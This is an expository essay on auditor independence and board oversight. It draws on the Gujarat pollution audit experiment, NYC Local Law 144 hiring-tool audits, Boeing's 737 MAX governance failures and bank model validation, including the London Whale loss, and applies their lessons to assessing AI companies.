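In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced environmental audits because government inspections had failed to control pollution. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. In the part of the system that Duflo and colleagues studied, each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year and sampled the wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then reported to both the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

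The safeguards were good on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

Prices suggest that many auditors skipped some of the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) to carry out. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

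The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment, in 2009 and 2010, on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
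- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

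Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

### Fewer false reports, and somewhat less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

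Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings across eight pollutants as within the limits, while back-checks found about 56%. This gap of 29 percentage points measures how often auditors falsely reported that a plant complied. Under the new system, the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported more violations at the plants assigned to it, which neither chose nor paid it, than at the plants that had hired it. The result was therefore not due to more honest auditors volunteering for the new system.

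A direct reporting line did not prevent this. Gujarat's auditors already sent their reports to the regulator, so no managers could soften them on the way. The plants influenced the auditors earlier, when they were deciding what to write. A board that receives an assessor's report unedited has the same problem if the assessor softened it to keep the contract.

The new system also reduced pollution, but this effect was smaller. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

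Honest reports led only the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution substantially, apparently because those plants were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities less than 10% of the time when the plant slightly exceeded a limit, but more than 70% of the time when it exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

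Every plant under the new system received all the changes, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Testing each change alone and in every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, and groups that small are too small for useful estimates.

The changes also depended on one another. If a central pool pays the fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can choose a lenient one. If auditors are assigned at random but the price is not controlled, an auditor may save money by skipping the measurements. Back-checks are weak if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. Without back-checks, an auditor can accept higher pay and not do a better audit.

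The bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no similar jump under the old system, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But all the assigned auditors became eligible at the same time, so there was no comparable group without bonuses. An organisation that copies only one of the four changes, such as random assignment, should not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

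The package would also be hard to apply in a market with few qualified assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more of them wanted assigned plants than the researchers could accommodate. If only five firms could test an advanced AI system and two of them already advised its developer, a random draw would have only three candidates, all of whom might hope for consulting work from the same developer later.

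Back-checks require a second group of experts to check the auditors' work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did this never competed for the plants' business, so they had little reason to protect the auditors. In a small field, the checker is likely to be a competitor with more reason to be lenient, because the firm it checks will review its work the next year, as in American accounting before 2002.

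Pollution auditors needed about three days a year at each plant. Assessors of an AI company's safeguards may need months to learn how its systems work, and randomly assigning a new assessor every year would waste much of that time. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments, but these also give the assessor and the client time to become friends.

The Gujarat audits also compared emissions with legal limits, and a second team could repeat the readings. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so an AI test can be even easier to repeat, provided the company keeps the same version of the model. It is much harder to back-check a judgement that a company's release process is adequate. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

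### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tools.

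The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

If the tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

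American regulators of employment discrimination have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign that a practice may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the tool, but it must publish a number that a rejected applicant could use in a lawsuit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the search will have missed some documents because each student spent at most 30 minutes on an employer. Even so, these numbers are very low for a city where automated hiring tools are thought to be common.

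Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the employers with no published audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

### What the employer decides

The employer first decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can use the same software and reach different answers because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Of the 26 employers that replied to questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

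The employer also chooses the auditor. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the tool, but the law sets few other requirements for independence. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law. Many auditors already had a relationship with the companies they audited, and in some early audits the auditor was another department of the same employer. Some interviewees sold advice alongside audits, while others pointed out that Sarbanes-Oxley restricts this in financial auditing.

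Finally, the employer and the auditor have considerable freedom to choose which data to examine. They can use the employer's own records, combine them with those of other employers, or use test data when there are too few real records. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results." *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, some of which relied on scores from a random-number generator. An audit based on random scores can follow the correct formula without showing anything about how the tool treats real applicants.

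Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 100 people applied without giving their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 60 ÷ 300, or 20%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.50. If the tool advanced them all, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

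Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%. The city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures from tiny samples, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

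### Good results and weak enforcement

In the audits that employers published, Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386, about 2%. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with two low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool.

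Selective publication would explain these results, and employers have a financial incentive for it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a full year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably tell an employer with a bad audit that publishing it is riskier than withholding it.

In the later collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is a share of whole audits, while the earlier study's 2% is a share of individual ratios. The earlier study had about 30 ratios per report. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one. The two figures therefore do not show that hiring tools became more biased.

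An active regulator could have caught some of the missing and defective audits, but the city relied mainly on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department responsible for the law. That department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, and the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

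The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to make most of the recommended changes. These changes include better handling of complaints and, in some cases, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. They should help the department find bad audits, but employers will still choose their auditors.

New York is weaker evidence on the client-pays problem than Gujarat because nobody assigned auditors to employers at random or repeated the auditors' measurements. Unclear rules and a passive regulator might have produced poor results even if the city had chosen every auditor. However, New York shows that a client can limit what the public learns without corrupting the auditor, by deciding that the law does not apply or by withholding an honest report.

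### Reputation and access

The usual defence of letting clients choose is that auditors have reputations to protect. If a firm approves everyone, people should eventually stop trusting its reports, and clients should stop paying for them. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this idea by using data from the Gujarat experiment to measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen of the firms reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, but a few were close to accurate.

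An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, but with so few firms, the difference could be due to chance. The more accurate auditor's plants also had about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants bought lenient audits.

Reputation therefore kept a few good auditors in business but did not make the rest honest. The head of the regulator said it knew which auditors were good, and the plants presumably knew too. A plant with high emissions could use that knowledge to find an auditor who would overlook them. The choice of assessor is also evidence for a board, whose directors might ask which stricter firms management considered and why it rejected them.

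A better argument for letting firms choose their auditor is that companies reveal more to assessors they know and trust. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said working closely with clients to improve their data made a better audit possible. Another said some clients shared little at first but gave full access once early results pointed to a problem. These are the opinions of people who sell audits, and none of the studies measured whether auditors chosen by their clients find more.

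There is a small piece of evidence against this argument from Gujarat, where plants with assigned auditors submitted audit reports about as often as other plants did, so they do not seem to have refused to cooperate. But a pollution auditor only needs access to the pipe or chimney, whereas an assessor of an AI company needs staff to explain the systems, provide internal records and mention tests that went badly. A hostile company could greatly slow that work without openly refusing anything.

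An assessor can work closely with a company for years without depending on its managers for the next contract. Independent directors could appoint the assessor for several years and write the required access into the contract. However, the White House accord of September 2026 leaves AI companies to choose their own outside auditors.

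## Boeing: safety engineering and the board

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX airliner, many of the people who checked its safety worked for managers who had to deliver it on time, whereas Gujarat's pollution auditors at least worked for separate firms. Some engineers raised doubts about the weakness that later brought down two aircraft, but those doubts did not reach the directors.

Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, gives a detailed account of what the directors knew. Morgan Zurn was then a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over how directors run companies incorporated in Delaware. Because the case was at an early stage, Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case settled before they could be tested at trial.

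### Software that relied on one sensor

Boeing's board approved the MAX in August 2011 to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. A completely new aircraft could have taken ten years, so the company put larger engines on an existing model. The new engines sat differently on the wings, and the nose tended to rise too far in flight. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

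MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Between 2004 and 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, received more than 216 reports of such sensors failing. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

In 2013 engineers proposed a feature that would have detected false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. The next year Boeing changed the software so it could also activate at low speeds, but did not update the safety assessment it had sent to the FAA. Boeing's internal analysis found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The analysts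 assumed a response within four seconds, so they judged a dangerous outcome almost inconceivable.

The first crash, of Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

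After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own analysis reached a similar conclusion. If crashes happened at random at that rate, the chance of another within 132 days, when the second crash happened, was between 11% and 17%. Directors could have weighed that risk against the cost of grounding the aircraft, but managers told them the MAX was safe.

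### Where engineers' concerns went

The FAA lets qualified employees of a manufacturer approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Before 2019, these authorised representatives reported to Boeing's business and programme managers, so refusing an approval could delay an aircraft their own manager had promised to deliver. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure.

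Business Jet Traveler reports that investigators found that concerns raised that year by a representative inside Boeing never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes. Telling the FAA might not have helped. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

Boeing had several engineering vice presidents report to both the engineering head of their business unit and the engineering chief of the whole company (Boeing, 2010). The second reporting line gave them a contact outside the business unit, but both lines ended with executives.

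Boeing's main internal channel for safety concerns also had no procedure for passing complaints, which middle managers handled, to the board. In summer 2018 a senior engineer at the 737 factory told the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. He said he had seen the military halt larger operations over lesser safety problems. The programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation, and the engineer retired soon afterwards.

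The head of internal audit reported to the board's Audit Committee as well as to the chief executive, and internal audit still reported to the committee after Boeing later moved it into the finance chief's group. But the audit plans mainly covered production and financial risks, and the auditors could not warn the board about a safety risk they had not been asked to examine. The shareholders alleged that the committee never discussed the safety of the MAX between its development and its grounding.

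### The directors' duty

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision, shareholders can hold directors liable if they failed to set up any system of reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, so even gross negligence is not enough. Judges have called this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

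In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about contaminated ice cream that had killed three people. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, so the directors had to try to build a board-level system for monitoring it rather than leave it to managers. Zurn held that aircraft safety was just as central to Boeing.

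None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular agenda item. When directors approved the MAX, nobody asked whether larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. Managers did not have to send the board safety reports, and employees had no way to send it complaints.

Directors therefore depended on what the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, chose to tell them. He first wrote to them about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, and said the fleet was safe. Their first call about it was 25 days after the crash, and attendance was optional. At the December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In late February 2019 they decided to delay any internal investigation, and a second aircraft crashed 13 days later.

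Boeing argued that the board had overseen safety by following the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn found that directors had followed the certification mainly to track production and revenue, and that meeting a regulator's requirements does not prove that a board has its own system for overseeing safety. The evidence that directors knew of the failure included emails that director Arthur Collins wrote after the second crash. Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and safety, and recalled that board meetings at Medtronic, a medical device company, had always begun with those topics.

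Zurn let the shareholders pursue the directors but dismissed their claims against Boeing's officers. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing because the claim legally belonged to the company. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer said the directors' insurance was the obvious source of so large a sum. The lawyer also thought it would have been very hard to prove that bad faith by the directors had led to the first crash, and that the claim about their inaction between the crashes was stronger.

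The settlement was about 1% of the $22.5 billion that Boeing estimated the crisis had cost it by 2020. Because insurers pay, a lawsuit of this kind is a fairly weak financial threat to an individual director, though few would want a judge to read their emails.

### The 2019 reforms

Boeing had begun to reorganise before the court ruled. In September 2019 it announced a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, and recommended creating a safety department and changing whom engineers reported to (Boeing, 2019). Five days later, it put both recommendations into effect (Boeing, 2019). The head of the new department, Beth Pasztor, reported jointly to the board committee and the chief engineer. Engineers throughout the company would now report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of their businesses, and the chief engineer reported to the chief executive.

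The department took charge of the authorised representatives and of investigations into undue pressure and anonymous safety complaints. The later settlement also required the board to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and required different people to serve as chair and chief executive.

These changes brought safety staff closer to the board but did not make them independent assessors. The department managed some of the work it reported on. According to the House Transportation Committee, Pasztor had also been lead administrator of the authorised representatives during the MAX's development. That experience was useful, but an informed outsider might worry about self-review.

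NASA had already tried a stronger separation. In 2003, after foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia*, engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the safety requirements and decide on every waiver, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. In the version NASA eventually adopted, engineering, safety and medical authorities work alongside each programme but are funded separately, and they can appeal disagreements up to the head of the agency. A programme manager therefore cannot waive a technical requirement alone. This gives safety staff more power than a reporting line to the board, which only lets them raise concerns.

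### The door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. A supplier had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to open the plug and repair the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without replacing the bolts, recording their removal or having anyone inspect the work.

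Shareholders sued again, and *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board that behaved very differently from the one in the first case.

| | Lion Air crash, 2018 | Door-plug failure, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, with at least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular place | Every meeting |
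| First meeting afterwards | Optional board call after 25 days | Safety committee within a day |
| Next steps | Directors postponed an investigation | Committee met twice more within a week and took part in a factory inspection |

The reforms had clearly improved the flow of information, but directors had received warnings about the factory for years. They knew that the workforce was inexperienced, that defective parts were arriving from the supplier, and that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In 2023 they received a report that this last problem had held steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement.

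Managers gave the directors most of these warnings, along with a plan for dealing with the problem. Directors also heard that the FAA had opened formal actions against Boeing, but the shareholders did not show that directors knew what those actions concerned. Some of those actions were about Boeing's policy on removing parts, the kind of work that went wrong on the door plug. An independent assessor could have told the directors what the FAA's complaints were about and tested whether management's plans were working.

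Zurn dismissed the second lawsuit in August 2026. The directors had built a reporting system and paid attention to it, and the law did not make them liable merely because a general risk had materialised. The judge also reasoned that treating every report as a red flag would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. That is sensible, because directors who feared that any warning could be used against them would ask for fewer reports.

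Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) treats it as reaffirming that bad faith is difficult to plead. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) says it may have reduced directors' exposure to liability. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represented Boeing and its directors, points out that detailed records of an engaged board help to defend against such claims. Boards therefore have a reason to collect safety reports even if the reports do not improve safety.

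Evidence from inside Boeing was less favourable than the board's records. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported to the FAA. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, though it had not investigated the door plug. Changing whom the authorised representatives reported to had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decided who would be furloughed. A representative who formally reported to an independent superior could therefore still have reason to fear a business manager.

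The panel also found that employees doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. Two months earlier, directors had learned that reports to Speak Up, one of these systems, had fallen in 2023. The drop could mean that there were fewer problems or that employees had stopped trusting the system.

An FAA audit after the door-plug failure identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements, some of them at the supplier. In June 2025 federal accident investigators linked the failure to "systemic nonconformance issues" in production. That September the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a 737 MAX after the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. The 2019 reforms should have prevented this sort of pressure.

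### Aircraft and AI models

Some AI companies have created board safety committees, but Boeing's committee operates within a system of aviation regulation that an AI company cannot create for itself. The FAA must certify an airliner's design against published standards before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in 2024 it limited production to 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's corrections. No American regulator licenses AI models before their release.

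Boeing's engineers could cite the established principle that the failure of one part should not bring down an aircraft. Financial auditors can also cite established principles, but AI testers usually cannot. Even settled standards do not guarantee safety. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules.

Weaker regulation may also weaken directors' legal duties. In the 2026 ruling, Zurn distinguished legal risk from business risk: directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over its ordinary business risks. If no law requires an AI company to run a particular safety test, a Delaware court might well treat the decision to skip it as a business judgement.

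## Model validation in banks

Banks have more practice than any other industry at having technical staff check quantitative models that other people built. Large banks use models to decide who gets a mortgage, value complicated contracts and estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. The employees who validate these models have the mathematical training to examine a colleague's work closely. Unlike the Boeing engineers who doubted MCAS, they also have the authority, at least on paper, to stop the bank from using a model.

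SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, was the main American text on model validation in banks until regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026. The details were in an attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with a national charter.

### Effective challenge

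The 2011 guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. The inputs can be expert opinions, provided the output is a number. The definition covers an ordinary credit score as well as a formula that turns loan officers' impressions of a borrower into a probability of default.

A model can harm a bank because it contains errors or because the bank misuses it. For example, a mortgage model built from the records of salaried borrowers may predict their defaults well for years, then predict defaults poorly when the bank starts using it to lend to self-employed people.

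The main safeguard is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally not have developed the model, use it or have a stake in whether it passes, and a bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They need to understand both the mathematics and the business that relies on the model. They also need enough formal authority, seniority or backing from top managers to get problems fixed.

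Many safety reviewers in other industries lack that standing. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should resolve a model's significant deficiencies before using it, or use it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

Banks could let developers do some of the validation testing, as long as an independent party reviewed their work critically and added to it. Regulators would judge independence by actions and outcomes, such as models that a bank had changed after validation. A validation team that had approved every model for five years would therefore need to explain why.

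### How validators test a model

Validation has three parts, beginning with conceptual soundness. For the mortgage model, validators would ask why the developers chose income and existing debt as inputs, whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's current customers, and what other methods would predict. They would also change the inputs slightly. If a borrower's estimated risk doubles when their income falls by 1%, the model is probably unstable.

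Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Validators check that the data still arrive correctly, that nobody has altered the code without permission, and that the bank has not extended the model to new products. They compare the model's estimates with those of another model, a step called benchmarking. They also count how often loan officers override the model, since frequent overrides suggest it is missing something.

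Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Banks can back-test value at risk, a standard measure of trading risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $100 million at 95% confidence, it should lose more than $100 million on only 5% of trading days, or about 12 or 13 days in a year of 250. If losses on different days are independent, a correct model would have 25 or more such days in fewer than one year in 1,000.

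The three parts catch different faults. A model can have a sensible design but a typing error in its code. Another can match five calm years of data and then fail in the first recession. The guidance called for banks to review every model at least once a year, and warned that risk estimates tend to become too optimistic in good times.

Validators are part of the bank's risk management, so they correspond to the monitoring specialists in the Three Lines Model, not to internal audit. Under the 2011 guidance, internal auditors checked whether the list of models was complete, whether validations happened on time and whether validators had the right incentives to report problems. They did not repeat the validators' tests. Internal audit reported its findings to the board or its delegate.

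The board was ultimately responsible for model risk but could leave most of the work to senior managers. Directors or their delegates approved the bank's model policies each year, and managers reported to the board on significant risks. A validator's objection would therefore normally reach directors through management, unless internal audit also noticed the problem.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase already had a specialist group for reviewing models when it lost more than $6.2 billion in the first nine months of 2012.

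The loss came from JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which was meant to manage excess cash while minimising risk. The office also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies seem to repay their debts. One of its London traders, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that he became known as the London Whale, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*.

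In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the bank over its own limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their actual risk, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). With the breach gone, the traders kept buying, and the credit portfolio grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

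New capital rules were coming and staff thought the old model overstated the risk, so the bank had respectable reasons for wanting a new one. But the 2011 guidance, issued nine months earlier, had warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them.

An internal task force at JPMorgan Chase reported in 2013 that the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next. Reviewers noticed this and approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process later. They had done little back-testing. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had led the reviewers to hurry and overlook flaws.

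The spreadsheets also contained a mistake in simple arithmetic. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Suppose the yearly cost of insuring a company's debt rises from 100 to 110 hundredths of a percentage point. The intended calculation is

(110 − 100) ÷ 105 ≈ 9.5%,

but the spreadsheet would give

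(110 − 100) ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8%.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halves every movement it affects. If a trader loses $2 million for each 1% move, a 9.5% move causes a $19 million loss, but the error makes it look like $9.5 million. The task force could not determine how much the error lowered the bank's actual figure, partly because it might not have affected every contract, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million to this one formula.

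A reviewer who read only the description of the model would have found nothing wrong with this step. Recalculating a single movement by hand would have exposed the error. Running the old and new models side by side for longer, and comparing them with actual profits and losses, might also have exposed it. The 2011 guidance recommended this comparison whenever a bank changed a model.

In February, another of the bank's risk measures projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. The measure covered extreme losses over a year, so it would naturally differ from a one-day figure for ordinary bad days, but a projection that large still called for an investigation.

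Little of this reached the directors. JPMorgan Chase conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a summary of its early findings, that the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter "were poor". The board's review committee later concluded that managers had not told the board about the dangers in the credit portfolio. Newspapers published the first stories about the trades on 6 April 2012. In May the bank went back to the old model and nearly doubled the average value at risk it had reported for the quarter, from $67 million to $129 million.

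A direct line from the reviewers to the board would have helped only if the reviewers had recognised the problem, but they had approved the model. Even without understanding the spreadsheet, directors could have asked whether the new model changed how much risk the limit allowed managers to take. It did, and a report showing both models' figures for the same day would have made this obvious.

### The 2026 guidance

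On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and those who perform it should still have the standing to bring about changes. It drops much of the surrounding detail, as a comparison in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) shows.

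| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex methods only; excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on separation, pay and authority | Enough "to maintain objectivity" |
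| Board | Approves policies yearly, directly or through delegates; receives audit findings | No specific duties |
| Departures from the guidance | Formally non-binding, but tied to supervisors' expectations | No supervisory criticism for these alone |

The case for the change is reasonable. A small bank gains little from validating a tool every year when the tool barely affects its decisions, and validators who must review everything have less time for the models that could cause the bank to fail. Sullivan & Cromwell expect the new text to make compliance less burdensome. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

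The London Whale case shows why the detail missing from the new guidance mattered. The new guidance allows that an "urgent business need" may justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. A trading office that has exceeded its risk limit will usually consider its need urgent. The 2011 text also described spreadsheets as particularly prone to error, while the new one mentions them only to exclude simple calculations. JPMorgan's model would still be covered because it applied statistical theory, but a bank could more easily overlook the arithmetic around it.

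The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers simpler machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applications. Banks must govern the excluded systems through their general risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says that regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

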